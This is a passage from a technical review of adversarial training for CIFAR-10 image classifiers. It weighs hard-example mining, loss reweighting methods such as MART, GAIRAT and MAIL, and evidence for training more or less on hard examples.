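The table compares HEM-1 with a baseline that used much less computation. One could use the computation for 100 epochs with HEM-1 to run 191 ordinary epochs, strengthen the training attack or train a larger network. Hwang and colleagues tried none of these as a control, so their experiment can't show that mining is a good use of the extra passes.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* is the best published guide to these choices, which it varied one at a time on CIFAR-10. Its baseline was a 28-layer wide network trained for 200 epochs with PGD-10 and no weight averaging. This network reached 50.80% robust accuracy under a combination of strong attacks that included most of AutoAttack's gradient-based part. The compute figures in this table are again estimates based on the number of passes and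 the size of the network.

| Change to the baseline | Added computation | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 epochs instead of 200 | 100% | −0.64 |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | 55% | +0.51 |
| 40 layers instead of 28 | about 50% | +1.09 |
| 34 layers, each twice as wide | about 400% | +2.11 |

Training for longer is the most direct control for HEM-1, and here it made the model slightly worse because of robust overfitting. Weight averaging slows that decline, so it might change the result. The deeper network did best and added about as much training computation as HEM-1 adds to a whole run, but it also takes more computation every time someone uses it, while mining adds none after training.

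Broader surveys are also discouraging about extra computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and fitted a curve to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

Doubling the computation multiplies accuracy by $2^{0.01}$, or about 1.007, which raises 50% to 50.35%. On this curve, the 45% more computation that HEM-1 adds to a run would gain about 0.2 points. The exponent is rounded and the fit is fairly loose. Debenedetti and colleagues also couldn't reproduce one leading published result, and fell more than 3.6 points short with what they believed was the same recipe. Still, the curve would have to be badly wrong for 45% more generic computation to gain 2.48 points.

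Computation seems to help more when there is also more data to train on. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it helped more when they added a million generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues balanced model size against the amount and quality of generated data, and matched the previous best robustness with 20% less training computation. With more computation, they reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. Adding generated images may therefore be a better alternative to mining than training longer on the original 50,000.

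On this evidence, HEM-1's gain is probably larger than the gain from using the same computation for longer training, more attack steps or a modestly larger network. The comparison is biased toward mining, though, because HEM-1's gain was measured under PGD-10 and most of these alternatives were tested against much stronger attacks.

OHEM requires no extra attacks, so it should be compared with the many other changes that also require none. In *Uncovering the Limits*, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 gained 0.88 points, and letting the training attack change pixels by up to 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 gained 1.01. OHEM's gain of 0.96 points is about what tuning a single setting might give.

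### Cheaper ways to find hard examples

Offline mining only needs to know whether the model fails on each image, so it may not need the full attack. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) tested the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues with attacks of different lengths:

| Attack | Test images misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| One step | 43.0% |
| Two large steps | 47.0% |
| Seven steps | 48.8% |
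| 100 steps | 52.8% |

The two-step attack, with steps of 8/255, caused about 96% as many errors as the seven-step attack. If both attacks cause errors on mostly the same images, two-step mining would produce nearly the same marks. Running it every epoch would keep the marks current and add 18% to the mining phase, which is less than HEM-4 adds.

The main risk of two-step mining is gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a model, trained with a single-step attack, that appeared 86% robust against a three-step attack but failed against a ten-step one. Two-step mining would miss most of that model's failures. Masking is less likely when training still uses ten steps, and an occasional PGD-10 check on a few hundred images should catch it.

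Another way to reduce computation is to stop attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. If 40% of images are misclassified after an average of five steps, a ten-step mining attack needs a fifth fewer steps in total.

Scoring the clean images would take even less compute. It needs one forward computation per image, roughly a third of a pass, and adds about 3% to an epoch. But marking only the misclassified images would select too few, because the model in the table misclassified only 12% of clean images, a quarter of the number that failed under seven attack steps. The scheme would have to rank images by something like the probability margin and mark the lowest, say, 40%.

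It is unclear whether that ranking would be good enough. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* used Kendall's tau to compare how models rank 500 validation images by survival under AutoAttack. Tau is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A baseline using clean difficulty reached 0.79, close to the agreement between different models. The paper concludes that much of what makes an image hard under attack is general difficulty.

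Liu and colleagues found a larger difference. They measured how far an image's position moves, on average, between two difficulty rankings of the same set. Identical rankings score 0, and unrelated rankings should score about 0.33 (the paper gives 0.375). Clean and single-step difficulty each differed from PGD difficulty by 0.17, about halfway to unrelated. However, the clean scores seem to come from a model trained in the ordinary way. Mining would score clean images with the adversarially trained model, so its ranking should be closer to the PGD one.

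All these shortcuts reduce the computation needed to find hard examples without changing the training attack. Other methods, including the one in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), save computation by attacking only some of the training images.

### If hardness is stable, why does frequent mining help?

Mining once and reusing the marks would require the fewest extra attacks, and there is good evidence that hardness is stable enough for this. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift*, the hardness rankings of 16 healthy models had an average pairwise tau of 0.82. Ignoring ties, this means that two models agree about 91% of the time on which of two images is harder. A model whose robustness had collapsed reached only 0.386. The choice of strong attack hardly mattered, since PGD-20 with five restarts reproduced AutoAttack's ordering with a tau of 0.984. But twenty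 steps from five starting points take 100 passes per image, so this result doesn't show that mining can be done with little computation.

Liu and colleagues found that the training-set ranking shifted by only 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale when they changed the network or the length of training. Their results for repeated runs with the same settings are less clear, since one comparison gives about 0.02 and another 0.09, but even 0.09 is far from the value unrelated rankings would give.

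Yet HEM-1 beat HEM-4 by 1.07 points, and the only intended difference was that HEM-4's marks could be up to three epochs older. That gap is larger than a rough calculation predicts. If old and new marks have a correlation of 0.82, as if they came from two separately trained models, and 40% of images are misclassified at both times, about 11% of the marked images would be out of date. Currently misclassified images would then fill 62% of the draws instead of 67%, compared with 40% under BOOT. If the gain is proportional to these extra draws, HEM-4 should keep at least four fifths of HEM-1's advantage over BOOT. It kept 63%, which puts its result about half a point lower than expected.

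Noise could explain much of that half-point shortfall. *Uncovering the Limits* reports a standard deviation of 0.23 points over ten training runs of its baseline. The guarded method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* has the same standard deviation over its four CIFAR-10 runs, on a ResNet-18 under PGD-10. The shortfall is a little under two standard deviations, but the full gap between HEM-1 and HEM-4 is about three, so mining frequency probably has some real effect, though its size is uncertain.

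Marking the averaged model's errors may help offline mining beat OHEM, but it can't explain the gap between HEM-1 and HEM-4, because both mark those errors.

The most plausible explanation is that current errors matter more than lasting difficulty. Even if the difficulty ranking stays the same, the cutoff between right and wrong can move, which changes the marks of images near it. Mining also makes its own marks outdated, because at the same 40% error rate an epoch skips 57% of the unmarked images, and the model may start to get some of them wrong. HEM-1 marks these new errors after one epoch, while HEM-4 may take four and meanwhile keeps giving triple weight to images the model has already learned. The tau of 0.82 compares separately trained models on images they never trained on, so it is weak evidence of how quickly marks change in a run like this.

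Research on ordinary training also supports updating the selection. *Beyond Sample Hardness* (2026) criticises fixed selections because they can't adapt as the model learns, and *RCAP* (2026) reports that methods which choose a new subset during training lose almost no average accuracy even when they discard much of the data. For adversarial training, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* argues that models learn hard examples mainly by memorizing them, so a fixed list of the hardest images could keep selecting images that teach the model little about other images.

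Whether lasting difficulty is enough to guide resampling could be tested directly with almost no extra computation. *RCAP* points out that fixed selections normally require training a model for several epochs just to score the data, but Hwang and colleagues already train for 100 epochs before they start resampling. During those epochs, one could record how often each image is misclassified under attack. Liu and colleagues found that ranking images by average error gives nearly the same result as ranking them by average loss (correlation about 0.95). The most frequently misclassified images could then get triple weight for the remaining 100 epochs, with no further mining. If that model came close to HEM-1's 58.56%, lasting difficulty would be enough and the 50 million extra passes would be unnecessary.

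## The case for training more on hard examples

The simplest explanation for mining's gains is that hard examples should get more training. Several groups argued for this between 2020 and 2022, usually by reweighting the loss instead of resampling. They reasoned that a model's capacity is limited. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and under the usual perturbation limit each can take up to 17 values. That allows about $10^{3780}$ versions of every image, and the model should classify all of them correctly. If it lacks the capacity to do this for the whole training set, training has to prioritize some images over others. More training on an image helps little if no attack comes close to changing its predicted class, while a failure shows where the decision boundary is wrong, so training should concentrate on the failures.

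*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* provides the main evidence about capacity. Its networks were large enough to fit every ordinary training image, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training they still made errors on attacked images. Much larger networks lowered that error only by a small constant factor. However, the wide network mentioned earlier eventually fit the whole training set under attack, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that a network of ordinary size can't fit everything in a training run of ordinary length.

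Safe images can dominate training through their number, even though the ordinary loss already gives more weight to each hard example. With cross-entropy, each image pushes up the output for its correct class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. Suppose 90% of images have a $p$ of 0.9 under attack and the other 10% have a $p$ of 0.4. The safe images then supply 60% of the total push. Tripling the weight of the hard images lowers this to 33%.

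*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to this imbalance. In its plain training run, the number of safe images jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate dropped, and kept growing, which left the few remaining failures with little influence on training.

### Training against the worst weighting

The formal version of the view adds a second adversary. The first one changes the pixels, and the second one decides how much each image counts:

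$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{w \in W}\;\sum_i w_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and $W$ is the set of weightings that the second adversary may choose from. If $W$ contains only the equal weighting, this is ordinary adversarial training. If it contains every possible weighting, the adversary puts all the weight on the image with the highest loss, and the model minimizes its maximum loss. Sets between these extremes give distributionally robust optimization.

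Boosting works similarly. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, trains a series of simple classifiers and raises the weight of examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, class AdaBoost with methods that aim to minimize the maximum loss. *A Distributionally Robust Boosting Algorithm* (2019) makes the connection explicit with a procedure that alternates between finding the worst weighting of the examples and updating the predictor.

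In theory, offline mining is an exact case of worst-case weighting. Let $W$ contain every weighting in which no image counts more than three times as much as any other, and score each image 1 if the model misclassifies it under attack and 0 if not. The worst-case weighting then gives every misclassified image three times the weight of a correctly classified one, which is the rule Hwang and colleagues used. At a 40% error rate, this raises the weighted error to 67%. In practice the match is imperfect, because the model trains on cross-entropy instead of the 0-or-1 score, and the record of which images it misclassifies goes out of date during the epoch.

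Some theory supports paying this much attention to the worst cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler proved that in some situations, better accuracy on the training set is crucial for good performance on new examples. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) applies worst-case weighting to adversarial training and reports better robustness on average and for the weakest examples.

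The standard objection is that the maximum loss is very sensitive to outliers. If someone has labeled a photograph of a frog "truck", the image will have a high loss because the label is wrong, and the second adversary will put its weight on that image. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler propose versions that can handle outliers. The GAIRAT paper suggests that images far on the wrong side of the boundary might be discarded, but its experiments give them large weights, like any other failure.

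The formal argument also depends on the model's limited capacity. If a model can bring the loss to zero on every attacked image, it minimizes the weighted loss under any weights, so the weights don't affect which solutions are best. They can still affect which of those solutions training reaches, but showing this requires a different argument.

### Resampling or reweighting?

The direct comparison in Hwang and colleagues used resampling, while most other methods for emphasizing hard examples use reweighting. On average the two are equivalent. Let $q_i$ be the share of training that image $i$ should get, $g_i$ its gradient and $N$ the number of images. Resampling draws image $i$ with probability $q_i$ and uses $g_i$ as it is. Reweighting draws all images equally often and multiplies the gradient by $Nq_i$. The expected gradients are the same:

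$$\sum_i q_i\, g_i \;=\; \sum_i \frac{1}{N}\,(N q_i)\, g_i$$

Resampling and reweighting differ in gradient variance. The mean squared size of the gradient is $\sum_i q_i \|g_i\|^2$ with resampling and $\sum_i N q_i^2 \|g_i\|^2$ with reweighting. If 40% of images are misclassified and get triple weight, the reweighting figure is 30% higher when all gradients are the same size, and 61% higher when the hard images' gradients are three times as large as the others. These figures assume independent draws. In practice, reweighting can go through a shuffled training set once per epoch, which removes some of the noise and might reverse the comparison.

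An, Ying and Zhu (2020) report in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that resampling does better than reweighting in regression, classification and a reinforcement-learning task when some subgroups are over- or underrepresented in the data. They attribute the result to more stable training. A plausible intuition is that tripling an image's weight triples the size of its step, which can overshoot, while drawing the image three times produces three ordinary steps, with the gradient recomputed before each one.

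In adversarial training, drawing an image repeatedly has another advantage over increasing its loss weight, because each draw gets its own attack, from a new random starting point and usually against slightly different model weights. Three draws can therefore produce three different adversarial examples instead of counting the same one three times, as tripling the loss weight does.

Reweighting has a practical advantage that may matter more, which is that each image's weight can be set after the attack, using its result. Resampling requires choosing the images before training attacks them. Both approaches take eleven passes per image used, but reweighting needs no separate mining run, always uses current information and doesn't skip any images. Applying triple weights in this way would add almost no computation to training, whereas HEM-1 adds 91% per epoch. The weights would depend on the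 errors of a model that is still changing, as OHEM's do, so the results might be worse. Hwang and colleagues compared only ways of resampling, so their experiment can't show whether reweighting works better or worse.

### Leaving hard images unperturbed

The best-known experiment in favor of hard examples is by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, and it misclassified 13% of the clean training images. They took these images and an equal number of correctly classified ones, then retrained the same network several times, each time treating one of the two sets differently. "Hard" here means that the model gets the image wrong even without an attack, a stricter test than the one Hwang and colleagues used.

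The network's final accuracy under PGD-20 dropped drastically when it trained on clean versions of the misclassified images and attacked versions of everything else. Accuracy dropped only slightly when the correctly classified set was kept clean instead. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact numbers.

This is good evidence that hard images matter, but it doesn't show that they need extra weight. The network trained on the hard images in both cases, and the only difference was that in one case they were not attacked. Fitting an ambiguous image without an attack may itself do harm by teaching the network to rely on fragile details. Opponents of extra weighting have used a different test, which removes the images altogether.

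Another result from the same experiment is evidence against the view that easy images teach little. When Wang, Zou and colleagues attacked the misclassified images with a single step instead of ten, robustness barely changed, which makes sense because the model already gets those images wrong and a stronger attack adds less. When they did the same to the correctly classified images, robustness fell, so the stronger attack on the easy images had been helping. On these results, one could save about 11% of the training passes by attacking the hardest 13% of images with only one step.

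Adding a loss term that keeps the model's predictions stable under attack helped most. The term improved robustness significantly when applied to the misclassified images, and less when applied to the correctly classified ones. This finding became the basis of Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART).

### What MART does to a hard example

For a clean image $x$ with label $y$ and an attacked version $\hat{x}$, MART's loss is

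$$-\log p_y(\hat{x}) \;-\; \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y} p_k(\hat{x})\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second penalizes the model for giving a high probability to any single wrong class. The third is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attack has moved the model's prediction, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, set to 5 or 6, and by one minus the probability the model gives the correct class on the clean image.

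Here is the calculation for two hypothetical pictures of cats, with only three classes and $\lambda = 5$:

| | Easy cat | Hard cat |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction (cat, dog, other) | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |
| Prediction under attack | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 1.90 |
| Wrong-class penalty | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Weight on the KL divergence | 0.5 | 3.5 |
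| Weighted KL term | 0.06 | 0.37 |

MART gives hard examples more weight. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ rises as the model gets worse at an image, so the hard cat's KL divergence gets seven times the weight of the easy cat's. The other two terms have no such factor. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) and *A3T* (2022) both interpret the formula this way.

But not all of the extra weight pushes the prediction towards the correct label. The KL term pulls the prediction under attack towards the clean prediction, which for the hard cat is mostly "dog". If we hold the clean prediction fixed and ignore the wrong-class penalty, the first and third terms together act like a cross-entropy loss with a softened label. That label is 97% cat for the easy cat, but 46% cat and 47% dog for the hard one. *A3T* similarly describes MART as, in effect, surrounding a misclassified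 image with new examples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. So MART trains more on hard examples, but the labels are in effect softer, which is closer to what the opposing side recommends.

MART's gains under PGD were large. Wang, Zou and colleagues report that it reached 58.56% accuracy under PGD-20 on a wide network at the best checkpoint, compared with 52.68% for plain adversarial training. At the last checkpoint the figures were 57.39% and 49.31%, so about two points of the final eight-point gap arose because robust overfitting reduced MART's accuracy less.

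It is harder to say how much of this came from the emphasis on hard examples. The most direct evidence is that removing the factor $1-p_y(x)$ lowered robustness significantly. But replacing the first two terms with ordinary cross-entropy also lowered it substantially, and the wrong-class penalty applies to every image. When the third term was applied to random portions of the training set, robustness rose steadily with the portion. The paper presents this as support for treating misclassified images differently, but because the portions were random, it shows only that the term is useful.

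### GAIRAT and MAIL

GAIRAT weights the adversarial loss itself, based on its count $\kappa$ of the PGD steps that an image withstands, out of a maximum of $K$. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

Unlike the $\lambda$ in MART, the constant $\lambda$ here controls how quickly the weight falls, and a very large value gives every image the same weight. The main experiments used $\lambda = 0$. GAIRAT divides the weights by their total in each batch. It uses equal weights in the first epochs because step counts are not very informative while the model is still poor.

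For example, with $K=10$, the attack might make the model misclassify one image after two steps and another after eight. The expression inside the tanh is then 3 for the first image and −3 for the second, so their weights are 0.998 and 0.0025. The first image counts about 400 times as much as the second, even though the attack succeeds on both. An image that the model still classifies correctly after all ten steps gets a weight of 0.00005.

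GAIRAT weights examples far more unevenly than offline mining does. If the attack flips 40% of a batch within three steps and never flips the rest, GAIRAT gives the other 60% less than 0.01% of the total weight. Tripling the weight of the flipped examples would leave the other 60% with a third.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that reweighting training examples raised a wide network's best-checkpoint accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.17 points. These are medians of five runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain, but later tests with stronger attacks reversed it.

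Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the idea but replaced the step count with their probability margin (PM). Their method, Margin-Aware Instance Reweighting Learning or MAIL, uses the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the margin at which the weight reaches one half, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. MAIL usually measures the margin on the attacked image. MAIL-AT, the version built on plain adversarial training, uses $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$, which gives high weights only to images the model gets clearly wrong. MAIL-TRADES, the version built on TRADES, uses $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$, so its weights change much more gradually with the margin. TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a KL term for stability under attack. MAIL-TRADES weights only this KL term.

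The cat and the truck from the earlier comparison of hardness measures show how much these choices matter. Both remain correctly classified through all ten attack steps, the cat with a margin of 0.02 and the truck with, say, 0.60. A third image, a bird, is misclassified after two steps and ends with a margin of −0.60. The table gives each image's weight relative to the bird's.

| Method | Bird | Cat | Truck |
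|---|---|---|---|
| Offline mining | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GAIRAT | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| MAIL-AT | 1 | 0.008 | 0.00002 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

GAIRAT gives the cat almost no weight, although the image is almost on the decision boundary and the method is supposed to favor such images. MAIL-AT does give the cat and the truck different weights, but both are very small. Only MAIL-TRADES weights the cat as an image that still needs more training.

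On a ResNet-18, MAIL-AT beat plain adversarial training by more than six points under PGD-100 but was slightly worse under AutoAttack, at 44.22% against 44.90%. MAIL-TRADES beat TRADES under AutoAttack by 50.60% to 48.10%, a gap several times the spread between runs. This suggests that moderate weights are safer than extreme ones, but MAIL-TRADES also leaves the loss on clean images unweighted, which could explain its gain instead.

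### Changing the loss or learning the weights

Increasing a hard example's weight may be a poor way to help the model learn it. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found that MART, GAIRAT and MAIL all scored below plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, yet they still think that training should focus on hard examples. In their simple model of training, where the outputs for an image can move freely, the correct class's lead over the others grows with the logarithm of the product of weight and training time. Tripling the weight therefore adds only about 1.1 to that lead, however long training continues.

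Their method applies a different loss to the hardest images in each batch (on CIFAR-10, the hardest 40% for a small network and 30% for a wide one). This loss treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question, and in the simple model it eventually makes the lead twice as large as any weighted cross-entropy would. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.4% on the small network and from 51.9% to 53.1% on the wide one, averaged over three runs. Applying the loss to every image gave worse results than applying it to the hardest 40%, because the model overfitted more. This is some of the best evidence for this view, since the gain holds under a strong attack and depends on singling out hard images, but it is much smaller than the gains GAIRAT and MAIL-AT reported under PGD.

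All these methods assume that hard images should count more and then choose a formula. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, let a small second network learn the weights instead. For every image, this network receives the gaps between the probability of the correct class and that of each other class. Training then repeats three steps:

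1. Make a trial update of the classifier using the current weights.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on attacked images from a held-out set of 1,000, and adjust the second network to reduce it.
3. Go back and make the real update with the new weights.

An image gains weight if training on it also helps with the held-out images. The second network still learned to give high weights mainly to images near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. Because it was not set up to favor these images, the result is a more independent sign that hard images are useful.

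On a wide network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 51.4%, and from 52.1% to 53.6% for a version built on TRADES. But Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, which gives each figure a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. A simpler version, which set each weight directly from how well the image's gradient matched the held-out ones, reached only 42.9%, so learning from held-out images isn't enough by itself. The method also has to attack a batch of held-out images for every update, which roughly doubles the number of passes.

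### Weak classes

The learned weights also differed between classes. Birds, cats and other animals often got high weights, and the model misclassified them more often under attack, while ships and automobiles tended to get low weights. Average robust accuracy hides differences in robustness between classes. If nine classes have a robust accuracy of 54% and cats have 14%, the average is still 50%.

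This is a reason to train more on hard examples even if doing so doesn't raise the average. Someone who relies on a classifier to recognize cats gains little from its robustness on ships. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, point out that where classes correspond to groups of people, some groups would get less protection than others. Formally, this corresponds to an adversary that chooses weights for whole classes instead of single images.

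Mou and colleagues find that individual images with high cross-entropy give more detailed information about the gap in robustness between classes than class labels do. Their method, Fair Adversarial Training (FairAT), uses data augmentation to make these hard examples more diverse. On CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer wide network, it raised average robustness by 2.13 points and worst-class robustness by 4.50.

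The weakest class can't account for most of the average gain, because it makes up a tenth of the test set and its 4.50-point gain adds only 0.45 points to the average. If the same class was weakest before and after, the other nine gained almost 1.9 points each on average, so its improvement doesn't seem to have hurt them as a group.

FairAT also differs from mining because it uses augmentation to give the model new variations of hard photographs, whereas triple sampling shows it the same ones more often. If hard examples do harm mainly because models memorize them, augmentation could help where repetition wouldn't. FairAT's gains therefore support focusing more on hard examples, but they are weaker evidence for repeating the same ones.

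## The case for training less on hard examples

If a model can only memorize its hardest images, showing it those images more often may teach it little about new ones. Liu and colleagues argued in 2021 that fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. Other researchers have since raised robustness by dropping some hard images or by training the model to be less certain about them.

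Many of the hardest images are ambiguous, unusual for their class or wrongly labeled, so what the model learns from other images doesn't help with them. Suppose a photograph of a frog has the label "truck". Ordinary training can fit it by making a tiny exception around that one image. Adversarial training requires the model to answer "truck" for every altered version within the limit too. The exception must then be far larger, and is hard to make without moving the decision boundary closer to ordinary frogs. A correctly labeled cat that looks like a dog causes a milder version of the same problem.

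Attacks also increase the influence of hard images on training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves this for a simple linear classifier. The influence of an image at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary is proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and an attack of size $\epsilon$ reduces the distance to $d-\epsilon$. An attack of size 1 raises this factor from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard image at distance 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy image at distance 4. Adversarial training therefore widens the gap between hard and easy images even when hard images get no extra weight.

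### Training on only the easiest or hardest images

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD for 200 epochs on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each class. They used their ranking by average loss to select the easiest and hardest images. Robust test accuracy never declined during training on the easiest subset, while a random subset produced the usual robust overfitting. The model trained on the hardest subset did little better than guessing on the test set, and training for 600 epochs or changing the optimizer didn't help. The pattern was the same on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

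*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* repeated the comparison with a 28-layer wide network and several perturbation limits. It measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), an efficient attack designed for reliable evaluation.

| Training | Clean accuracy, easiest 10,000 | Clean accuracy, hardest 10,000 | Robust accuracy, easiest 10,000 | Robust accuracy, hardest 10,000 |
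|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.46% | 77.60% | – | – |
| PGD, limit 2/255 | 75.66% | 45.47% | 62.00% | 22.54% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% | 51.51% | 9.04% |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% | 39.56% | 8.68% |

Models learned almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest in ordinary training, so hard images contain useful information. But adversarial training on the hardest images, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, gave lower robust accuracy than the 10% expected from guessing. The hard set has many more images of some classes than of others, which may explain part of the failure. This imbalance can't explain all of it, because Liu and colleagues balanced the classes and also got results near chance.

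Liu and colleagues explain the growing gap with a model simple enough to solve. Each of two classes is a noisy cloud of points, one on either side of a boundary, and a logistic regression model trains on clouds whose centers lie at distance $r_l$ from that boundary. When tested under attack on clouds at distance $r_k$, it makes errors at the rate

$$\Phi\big(r_k\, g(r_l) - \epsilon\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The factor $g$ measures how well the direction that the model learned matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. It is higher for easy training data, because the noise hides the direction less when the clouds are far apart.

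For example, suppose $g$ is 0.6 after training on hard data and 0.9 after training on easy data, and the test clouds lie at distance 3. Without an attack, the error rate is 3.6% for the model trained on hard data and 0.3% for the model trained on easy data. With an attack of size 1, the rates rise to 21% and 4.5%. The attack therefore widens the accuracy gap from 3 to 17 percentage points for the same two values of $g$.

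Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how sharply a well-fitted deep network's output can change with its input. The bound rises with the difficulty of the training data and with the perturbation limit. They also estimate an upper bound on this sensitivity for their trained networks. The estimate is about 145,000 after training on the easiest images, 936,000 on random ones and 5.7 million on the hardest. Such estimates can be far above the true values, so their order is more informative than the numbers themselves.

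Training on hard images alone is much more extreme than mining, though, because mining still draws many images that the model gets right. A model might learn nothing from hard images alone but still benefit from them once it has learned the basics from easy ones. The logistic model doesn't settle this either, since it compares training sets of equal size and doesn't cover adding hard examples to easy ones.

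### When models fit the hard images

Liu and colleagues split the whole training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's average loss during normal training. The loss fell fastest for the easy images early in training and for the hard ones late in training, when the robust test error also rose. The wide network in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* showed the same pattern. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, its robust accuracy rose on the 10,000 hardest training images, stayed flat on the 10,000 easiest, and fell on the test set.

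The timing is suggestive, but the drop in the learning rate could have caused both changes independently. A further experiment in the same paper is better evidence of cause. It trained a model on 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images until the learning rate dropped, then continued with all the images, only the random ones or only the hard ones. Robust test accuracy rose with only the random images and fell in the other two cases.

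The paper also found direct evidence of memorization. A model trained without the 5,000 hardest images classified none of them correctly under attack, while robust accuracy on those images approached 100% when they were included in training. The zero is partly due to selection, since the images were ones that models often get wrong. But the near-perfect score shows that a network can fit images it has no general way of recognizing.

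Azizmalayeri, Zarei and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training*, tested this by adding 50 CIFAR-100 images to the training set, each with a random CIFAR-10 label. The images came from classes that don't exist in CIFAR-10, so none of the labels could be correct. After 50 epochs, the model gave 40 of the 50 images their random labels.

### Removing the hardest images

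If memorizing hard images does harm, removing them should help. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tested the best checkpoint with A³.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. The paper reports no repeated runs, but if its results vary as little between runs as those in *Uncovering the Limits*, the robust gain is unlikely to be chance. Removing the easy images lowered accuracy by 2.09 points, a larger drop than one might expect.

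Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered clean accuracy at the end of training from 86.82% to 82.31%, but lowered robust accuracy only from 46.07% to 45.67%. The correct labels of these images apparently contributed almost nothing to robustness. Training without these images from the start raised final robust accuracy to 48.81%.

Removing the hardest images improved robust accuracy until about 20% of the images were gone, after which it began to fall. The best amount to remove also depends on the perturbation limit. At 2/255, removing even the hardest 10% lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 83.04% to 82.70%. At the usual limit, removing 10% raised accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 52.56% but lowered it under PGD from 56.44% to 56.18%.

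Liu and colleagues also argue against simply discarding hard images. They trained on the easiest 10,000 images, then the easiest 20,000, and so on up to the full 50,000. With early stopping, each harder group of images still improved the model. The timing differed from the experiments in which removing a fifth of the data helped. Liu and colleagues left the hard images out for the whole run. In the runs that tested different amounts of removal, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* trained on everything until epoch 90 of 110 and then removed the hard images. This difference could explain the apparent contradiction if hard images are useful early in training and harmful once the learning rate drops and the model starts to memorize them. Neither paper tests this explanation directly by removing the same images at different times.

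The hardest images come disproportionately from a few classes, so removing them also changes how often the model sees each class. In the paper's TRADES experiments, which used four hardness scores, removing the hardest 10% of images overall raised accuracy under A³ by 0.17 to 0.56 points. Removing the hardest 10% within each class changed it by between −0.11 and +0.14 points. These differences are small enough for noise to matter, but they suggest that some of the benefit comes from training less on difficult classes rather than on difficult images. That could be a problem for anyone who needs the model to recognize those classes.

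### A mathematical model of memorization

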